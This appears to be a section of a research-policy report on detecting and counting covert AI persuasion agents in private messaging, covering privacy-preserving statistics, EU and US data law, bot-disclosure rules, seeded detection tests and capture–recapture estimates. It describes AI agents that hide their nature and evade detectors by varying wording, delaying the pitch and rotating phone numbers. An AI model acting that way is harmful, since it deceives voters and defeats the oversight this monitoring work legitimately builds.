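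Scanning messages for AI persuasion would be harder than scanning for known images. An AI agent writes something different to each person, so there is no list of messages to match. The software would have to determine whether a stranger was trying to change someone's mind, which friends and relatives also do. If 100 million people each had ten active conversations and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would report ten million innocent conversations.

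The existing exception wouldn't permit scanning messages for persuasion. It covers only the detection of child sexual abuse, and software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to abuse, without working out what the messages are about. A persuasion detector would probably need to know the subject to tell a campaign for a candidate from a chat about football. The exception does have one rule worth copying, which is that services using it must report how many errors their software makes. WhatsApp doesn't do this for its account bans.

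Scanning is easier to defend if it only warns the person holding the phone. An app could point out that a new contact's messages resemble a known scam and send nothing to the company. False alarms would still annoy people and make them suspicious of real friends, but they wouldn't put private messages in front of a reviewer. Researchers would learn nothing about the campaign unless some of the people warned reported it.

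### Publishing a count without exposing anyone

Even a published total can reveal something about one person. Suppose a panel reports that three members in a county talked to a covert agent, and the next week, after one member quits, it reports two for the same period. Anyone who knows who quit can tell that this person had talked to the agent.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. In the simplest version,

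published count = true count + Laplace noise

Laplace noise is usually close to zero but occasionally large. Its scale is 1/ε and its standard deviation is √2/ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise. A smaller ε also gives panelists more protection. If each panelist can change the count by at most one, adding or removing any one of them changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε.

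An observer might know which of the other panelists talked to the agent and think there is a 50% chance that the last one did. The published count can raise that probability to at most 73% if ε is 1 and about 52% if ε is 0.1.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Range containing 95% of the noise | Chance of publishing 3 or more when the true count is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −3 to 3 | 2.5% |
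| 0.5 | 2.8 | −6 to 6 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 14 | −30 to 30 | 37% |

A panel that recorded three contacts could publish a useful figure with ε at 1. The published figure would usually be between 0 and 6, and a figure of 3 would be unlikely if nobody had been in contact with the agent. With ε at 0.1, the same panel might publish 17 or −11, each off by 14, and readers would learn almost nothing. In a national panel of 3,000, each member represents about 89,000 American adults, so an error of 14 would represent about 1.3 million people.

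The noise is the same size whatever the true count is, so counts for small campaigns are the hardest to publish safely. Noise of 14 would change a count of 300 panelists who had talked to an agent by only about 5%, and a messaging service's count of 42,000 recipients by much less. A panel ten times as large would make a small campaign easier to measure, because it would include about 30 contacts instead of three and the noise would not grow, but researchers would have to monitor ten times as many people's messages.

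Frequent publication weakens privacy protection, because the ε values of separate releases add up. A panel that published a fresh total every week for a year and wanted an overall ε of 1 would have to give each total an ε of about 0.02, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 74. It could avoid most of this noise by counting each person only in the week an agent first contacted them. Each panelist would then affect only one of the 52 totals, so every total could have an ε of 1. However, the panel would lose information about how long conversations lasted.

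Researchers should also count people instead of messages. A person who exchanged 94 messages with an agent would change a message count by 94, and hiding that would take 94 times as much noise as hiding one person in a count of people.

Schaffner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing WhatsApp research had not used differential privacy. Differential privacy would protect only the published figures, because the original messages would stay on the researchers' server, where a thief could take them or a court could demand them. It also can't protect a panelist when the panel publishes a specific warning, such as an agent's phone number. If the operator gave each target a different number, the operator will know which target was the panelist.

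### Data-protection law and research

The GDPR allows research on private persuasion but makes it difficult, because it gives political opinions special protection, as it does data about health and religion. Researchers can use a panelist's political opinions with the panelist's explicit consent. For the other people in a chat, they need another legal basis, such as an exception for scientific research in EU or national law, and these exceptions differ between countries.

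The GDPR normally requires researchers to tell people when they get data about them from someone else. It waives this duty if telling them would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the research. The last exception could cover a suspected covert agent. It would be harder to apply to a panelist's relatives, colleagues and other contacts, although notifying hundreds of thousands of them could well count as disproportionate effort.

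Researchers must also collect only the data they need and use safeguards such as replacing names with codes. If a team can still reverse the codes, the coded data generally remain personal data for that team. The GDPR therefore still applies to a project that keeps a secret key to match phone numbers between donors. Deleting the key protects donors better, but the project can then no longer match their contacts with those of people who join later.

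### Access to companies' data in the EU

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets researchers request data that companies don't publish. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need the data to study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections. This procedure has been running since October 2025. A separate rule covers public data.

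Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act mostly doesn't cover private messages. The Partnership for Information and Democracy explains that the law's definition of an online platform excludes communication between a limited number of people. The Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform in January 2026, but only because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature. A researcher could ask for data about a channel with a million followers, but probably not about an account that had private chats with 20,000 people.

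Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act may still help researchers study the public side of a private campaign. Some operators use advertisements to draw people into chats, and if the ads run on a designated platform, researchers could ask who paid for them and how many people clicked. Article 40 applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service.

Alphonso and colleagues want governments to create legal frameworks for data donation and platforms to give researchers access to viral content, such as messages that WhatsApp labels as forwarded many times. The legal frameworks would help researchers measure AI campaigns. The second proposal would protect ordinary private chats, but it would miss an agent that writes a new message for each person, because nobody has to forward those messages.

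A messaging service that wanted to help researchers would also face legal limits. EU law protects the confidentiality of metadata as well as content, which is why services needed a special exception to scan for child abuse. A service could most easily share totals with random noise added, such as the number of people a banned network contacted.

### Access in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 40, so researchers depend on what companies and users choose to give them. The federal Stored Communications Act generally bars a service from disclosing the content of messages unless the sender or a recipient consents. A voter who talked to an AI agent can therefore consent to disclosure without the campaign's agreement, but the service can still refuse.

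The act restricts metadata less, and services can generally share it with anyone except a government body. A public university may count as a government body, and phone carriers face separate limits on sharing customer records. A company could therefore lawfully give a private university more metadata than it would volunteer.

Federal law allows a call to be recorded if one participant consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential calls. A panel that recorded calls from suspected AI agents would have to exclude those states or announce the recording, and the announcement might end the call.

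Federally funded studies also need approval from an ethics board. The board can waive consent for the other people in a chat if the risk to them is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Researchers can make that case more easily if they collect coded phone numbers than if they collect whole conversations. They can sometimes get a federal certificate that protects identifiable data from court orders, but the National Institutes of Health issues these mainly for health-related research, so a study of election texts may not qualify.

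## Testing the instruments on known campaigns and combining their results

Even with all the consent and legal access they need, researchers may be unable to interpret a finding of no covert AI agents. There may have been none to record, or the panel's software may have missed them. The strength of the finding depends on the share of contacts the software can detect. If a national panel of 3,000 people can detect every contact but records none, covert agents probably reached fewer than about 270,000 American adults. If it can detect only one contact in ten, they could have reached up to 2.7 million. Researchers can estimate this share by testing the panel on campaigns whose size they already know.

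### Scoring a panel against a declared campaign

A campaign that admits to using an AI agent can supply the true number of people it contacted. The Wisconsin group texted about a quarter of the state's adults, so a panel of 660 randomly chosen residents should include about 164 recipients, give or take 22. If the panel recorded only 80, the vendor could check, with the panelists' permission, which of their phone numbers it had texted. If it had texted 160, the software missed half the recipients. If it had texted 80, the software worked, but the panel had too few of the voters the campaign was looking for.

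A declared campaign can also show how often people report the messages they receive. If a tipline received 585 tips about the Wisconsin texts, roughly one recipient in 2,000 would have reported them. Fifty tips about another campaign would then suggest that it had contacted 100,000 people. But if that campaign hid its purpose and people reported it a fifth as often, the true number of people contacted would be 500,000.

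The vendor's figures have to be good enough to serve as a benchmark. The two published counts of Wisconsin conversations differ by a factor of about two, so researchers couldn't use them to score a panel's estimate more precisely than that. Spending reports are even weaker, because $84,000 buys 1.2 million texts at seven cents each but 2.8 million at three cents. A phone carrier's count of texts and replies would be a useful check on both. Campaigns reluctant to go public might still cooperate if researchers published only the panel's score, and only after the election. Researchers should also commit to their own estimate before they see the vendor's number.

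### What disclosure rules require

Rules requiring campaign bots to identify themselves would make declared campaigns easier to recognize in a panel's records. According to NPR, campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, but the laws appear to be narrower than that.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires a fixed disclaimer on political content that uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human", but exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. An AI phone call in a candidate's voice would need the disclaimer, but an agent that only sends text messages probably wouldn't. The law took effect on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill mandating disclosure of use of artificial intelligence in political communications* (2025).

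California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that California's 2018 law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity with the intent of deceiving them about the content of a message and influencing their vote. A campaign that discloses the bot is not liable. "Online" means public-facing websites and apps, which may not include ordinary text messages. The 2025 bill would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked. The duty to answer would have been especially useful to researchers, since a volunteer could have asked whether an account was a bot. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) lists the bill as held in committee in August 2025.

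New Jersey's proposal fits texting agents better. National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) describes bill A4729, which would cover chatbots that give voters information about elections or about a candidate's record, positions or qualifications. These chatbots would have to disclose the use of generative AI before delivering the content, with a penalty of $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for later ones. LegiList's *A 4729* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 11 May 2026 as the latest action. None of the three American measures would require a campaign to report how many people its bot contacted.

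Brazil has gone further. TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), a bulletin from the country's electoral court, describes a requirement that AI-made campaign material name the tool used to make it. The court also bans using chatbots or robots to boost campaign content, even if the content is true. In March 2026 it issued rules forbidding AI chatbots from recommending candidates, but The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that chatbots were still doing so in April. Journalists could discover this because anyone can question a public chatbot, but only the recipients of a texting agent's messages can see whether it identified itself. A panel would therefore be one of the few ways to check compliance.

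A good score on declared campaigns doesn't show that a panel can find hidden ones. Declared campaigns tend to use registered numbers, a standard opening text and a label identifying the sender as an AI, and the software may be recognizing those features. Researchers could delete the opening text, the sender's name and the label from the recorded conversations and rerun the software. This would be a harder test, but the remaining messages would still come from an agent that made no effort to hide.

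### Seeding harmless campaigns

In a seeded test, researchers run the campaign themselves. Suppose 200 panelists agree that a stranger may contact them in the next six months about something harmless, such as visiting a local museum. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to an AI agent and 100 to human volunteers who chat without promoting anything. The staff who look for campaigns don't know who is in the test. If they flag 60 of the AI conversations, they catch about 60% of such contacts, with a plausible range of 50% to 70%. A smaller test can be misleading, because staff could flag none of ten seeded conversations even if their true detection rate were as high as 26%.

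The human conversations are used to measure the false-alarm rate, and a test needs many more than 100 of them. Even if staff flagged none of the 100, the rate could be as high as 3%, which is far too high when perhaps one conversation in 1,000 belongs to a campaign. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 human conversations with no false alarms.

Researchers should also vary how well the agent hides. One version could send everyone the same opening text, another could write a new opening for each person, and a third could make small talk for two weeks before mentioning the museum. If staff caught 95% of the first and 10% of the third, the average would be much less useful than the two figures.

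The same method can test a tipline, but consent is a bigger problem there. People who know a test is coming will be more suspicious than usual, so the tipline will seem more sensitive than it is. It would help if researchers described the test vaguely and waited a long time before running it. An ethics board might accept both if the messages are harmless and the researchers explain everything afterwards.

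Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors in simulations. They argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to learn how groups of malicious agents behave, because defenders can't see how real ones make decisions. Researchers would release AI agents into an artificial social network that copies a real platform's connections, posting rhythms and recommendation system, then see which agents the detectors miss. A simulation can test thousands of tactics without contacting anybody, but it can't show whether a real person would become suspicious, report the conversation or pause the recording.

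Both kinds of test cover only the tactics researchers think of. A real operator whose accounts keep getting caught will change tactics. Researchers could imitate this by hiring a separate team to run the seeded agent and paying the team for every conversation that goes undetected. The catch rate would then be more realistic, but a well-funded operator might still find a method the team had missed.

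### Estimating the campaigns that nobody found

Testing an instrument on known campaigns shows how much it misses. With two instruments, researchers can also estimate how many campaigns both missed, using capture–recapture. Biologists developed this method to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

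Suppose a tipline finds 12 campaigns, a panel finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The panel found 4 of the tipline's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all campaigns, then its 10 campaigns imply a total of 30:

estimated total = campaigns on list 1 × campaigns on list 2 ÷ campaigns on both = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different campaigns, so about 12 remain undiscovered. However, this estimate is very imprecise because the overlap is so small. Even if the method's assumptions all hold, an overlap of 4 is compatible with any total from about 19 to 90.

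*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) sets out those assumptions. The set of campaigns must not change during the study, and the two sources must list campaigns independently. At least one source must be equally likely to list every campaign. Neither list may contain duplicates or things that aren't campaigns, and researchers must correctly match campaigns across the lists.

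| What goes wrong | Example | Effect on the estimate of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The sources share leads | The tipline gives a phone number to the panel's staff, who search for it | Too low |
| Both sources find the same easy campaigns | Large, clumsy campaigns appear on both lists | Too low |
| The sources look in different places | The tipline receives WhatsApp chats and the panel records SMS | Too high |
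| Researchers miss matches | They recognize only 2 of the 4 shared campaigns | Too high (60) |
| Researchers make false matches | They wrongly treat 2 more pairs as the same campaign | Too low (20) |
| A list includes something else | 3 of the tipline's 12 campaigns are really groups of volunteers | Too high (the correct figure would be 22 or 23) |

Unequal chances of capture are the most serious problem in counting covert campaigns. Suppose there are 20 careless campaigns, each with a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and 40 careful ones with a 5% chance. Each list would contain about 12 campaigns and the overlap would be about 5, so the formula would give a total of roughly 28 instead of 60. This would happen even if the two sources never shared information. The estimate also leaves out any campaign that neither source could detect.

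Sharing leads is easier to prevent, but doing so could delay a warning to voters, because a panel's staff need phone numbers from a tipline to find more recipients. The tipline could instead share its leads, and the panel's staff could keep a dated record of the campaigns they found on their own and use only those in the calculation.

### Matching campaigns that share no wording

To count the overlap, researchers have to decide whether a conversation from the tipline and one from the panel belong to the same campaign. If they match by wording, they will miss pairs that an AI agent worded differently for different people, and overestimate the total. If they match by topic or candidate, they may merge separate campaigns and underestimate the total.

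Phishing researchers have faced a similar problem, because the criminals who use fake websites to steal passwords keep changing their web addresses. Under one rule in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology*, reported addresses count as a single attack if they have the same host name, target the same company and appear in reports within seven days of each other. An equivalent rule for AI campaigns might group messages sent from the same number about the same candidate within the same week. It would fail if the operator used a new number for each person.

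*Fishing for phishes* (2007) is the closest precedent for the whole calculation. It grouped phishing sites that behaved alike in several ways into scams, then applied capture–recapture to two lists of the sites over 80 days. The two lists captured about 40% of the scams, but about 80% of the blocks of neighbouring internet addresses that hosted them. Researchers studying AI persuasion would also have to choose what to count, because they could find most of the texting companies involved while missing most of the companies' clients.

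Researchers can correct the total if they know how often their matching fails. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, considers a correction based on a rematch study, in which staff match a sample of the records again to estimate the errors. If the original matching finds only two-thirds of true matches, an observed overlap of 4 suggests a real one of 6, and the estimate falls from 30 to 20. Dasylva and colleagues point out that checking by hand is expensive for large datasets. Here it would be manageable, because comparing 12 campaigns with 10 others involves only 120 pairs, but the checkers would still need evidence beyond the wording.

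A third list, perhaps from AI developers, would help researchers see whether two of the sources tend to find the same campaigns. It would also spread a small number of campaigns over more combinations of lists, leaving some combinations empty. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) develops methods for when two of the lists have nothing in common. With only two lists, having no overlap gives no estimate, because the calculation would divide by zero. If there were 200 campaigns, lists of 12 and 10 would have no overlap about 53% of the time.

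### Who could run the instruments

Few tiplines or research groups would have more than one list, so someone has to hold them all. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, nongovernmental organizations and international institutions that would standardize evidence and help them respond faster. It would collect narrowly defined data while protecting privacy, and give approved researchers a secure place to analyse them. It would also use journalism, reports from civil society and whistleblowers. For severe cases that cross borders, an impartial international body could investigate and publish verified reports, which national regulators could then use as evidence.

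The proposal deals mainly with groups of AI agents on social media, but a network like this could also compare lists of private campaigns. Members could share coded phone numbers, dates and counts without sharing conversations. The proposal gives the observatory no power to demand records from a messaging service or AI developer. Schroeder and colleagues separately want companies to disclose promptly when they flag accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and governments to encourage access for researchers. Without those changes, the observatory would depend on what companies chose to provide.

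The National Democratic Institute's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* is a guide for nonpartisan citizen groups that observe elections in their own countries. It covers AI-made political content, chatbots as a source of voter information, and the use of AI in running elections. Most of its methods for tracking content use public social media accounts. The guide advises observers to acknowledge this limit in their findings, because AI-made content may also spread on less transparent services such as WhatsApp.

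| Instrument | AI Influence Observatory | Citizen observers |
|---|---|---|
| Tipline | Could combine tips from many countries | Could run one with local fact-checkers |
| Sentinel panel and seeded tests | Possible through university members with steady funding | Too expensive for most groups |
| Audit of public chatbots | Could standardize questions across countries | Already practical |
| Service metadata and AI developers' records | Only with companies' cooperation or a new law | Could ask companies for totals |
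| Capture–recapture | Well placed, if members keep separate lists | Could contribute a list |

Observers can audit chatbots with few resources. The guide describes how Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, tested four chatbots in Sri Lanka in 2025. The group asked each one the same 18 questions in English, Tamil and Sinhala, then graded the answers for accuracy or bias. The chatbots often got voting procedures wrong, and questions in Tamil or English were more likely to get inaccurate or biased answers than those in Sinhala. Because companies update their models often, the guide recommends asking the questions in the same order, testing the chatbots at nearly the same time and saving every answer. It also recommends a pilot outside a critical election period, which would be a good time for a small seeded test too.

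Cost limits both kinds of organization. The National Democratic Institute says observers can do most of this monitoring centrally with a small staff, but they still need to pay for software, chatbot subscriptions, speakers of every relevant language and sometimes psychological support. Funding for citizen observers is falling worldwide, and commercial tools for tracking social media are becoming more expensive. Schroeder and colleagues give no budget for their observatory. Payments to a 3,000-person panel alone could exceed $1 million a year, and the observatory would need that money between elections too, so that the panel is already running when a campaign begins.

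The observatory's independence may be harder to secure than its funding. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools that help them. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms. Yet they want governments to launch the observatory, and some of those governments would be run by parties whose campaigns it should examine. Funding from AI companies would create a similar conflict of interest. Having several funders with multi-year commitments would reduce the pressure from any one of them. The observatory could also publish its criteria for calling something a campaign before each election, so that it couldn't adjust them after learning whose campaign it had found.
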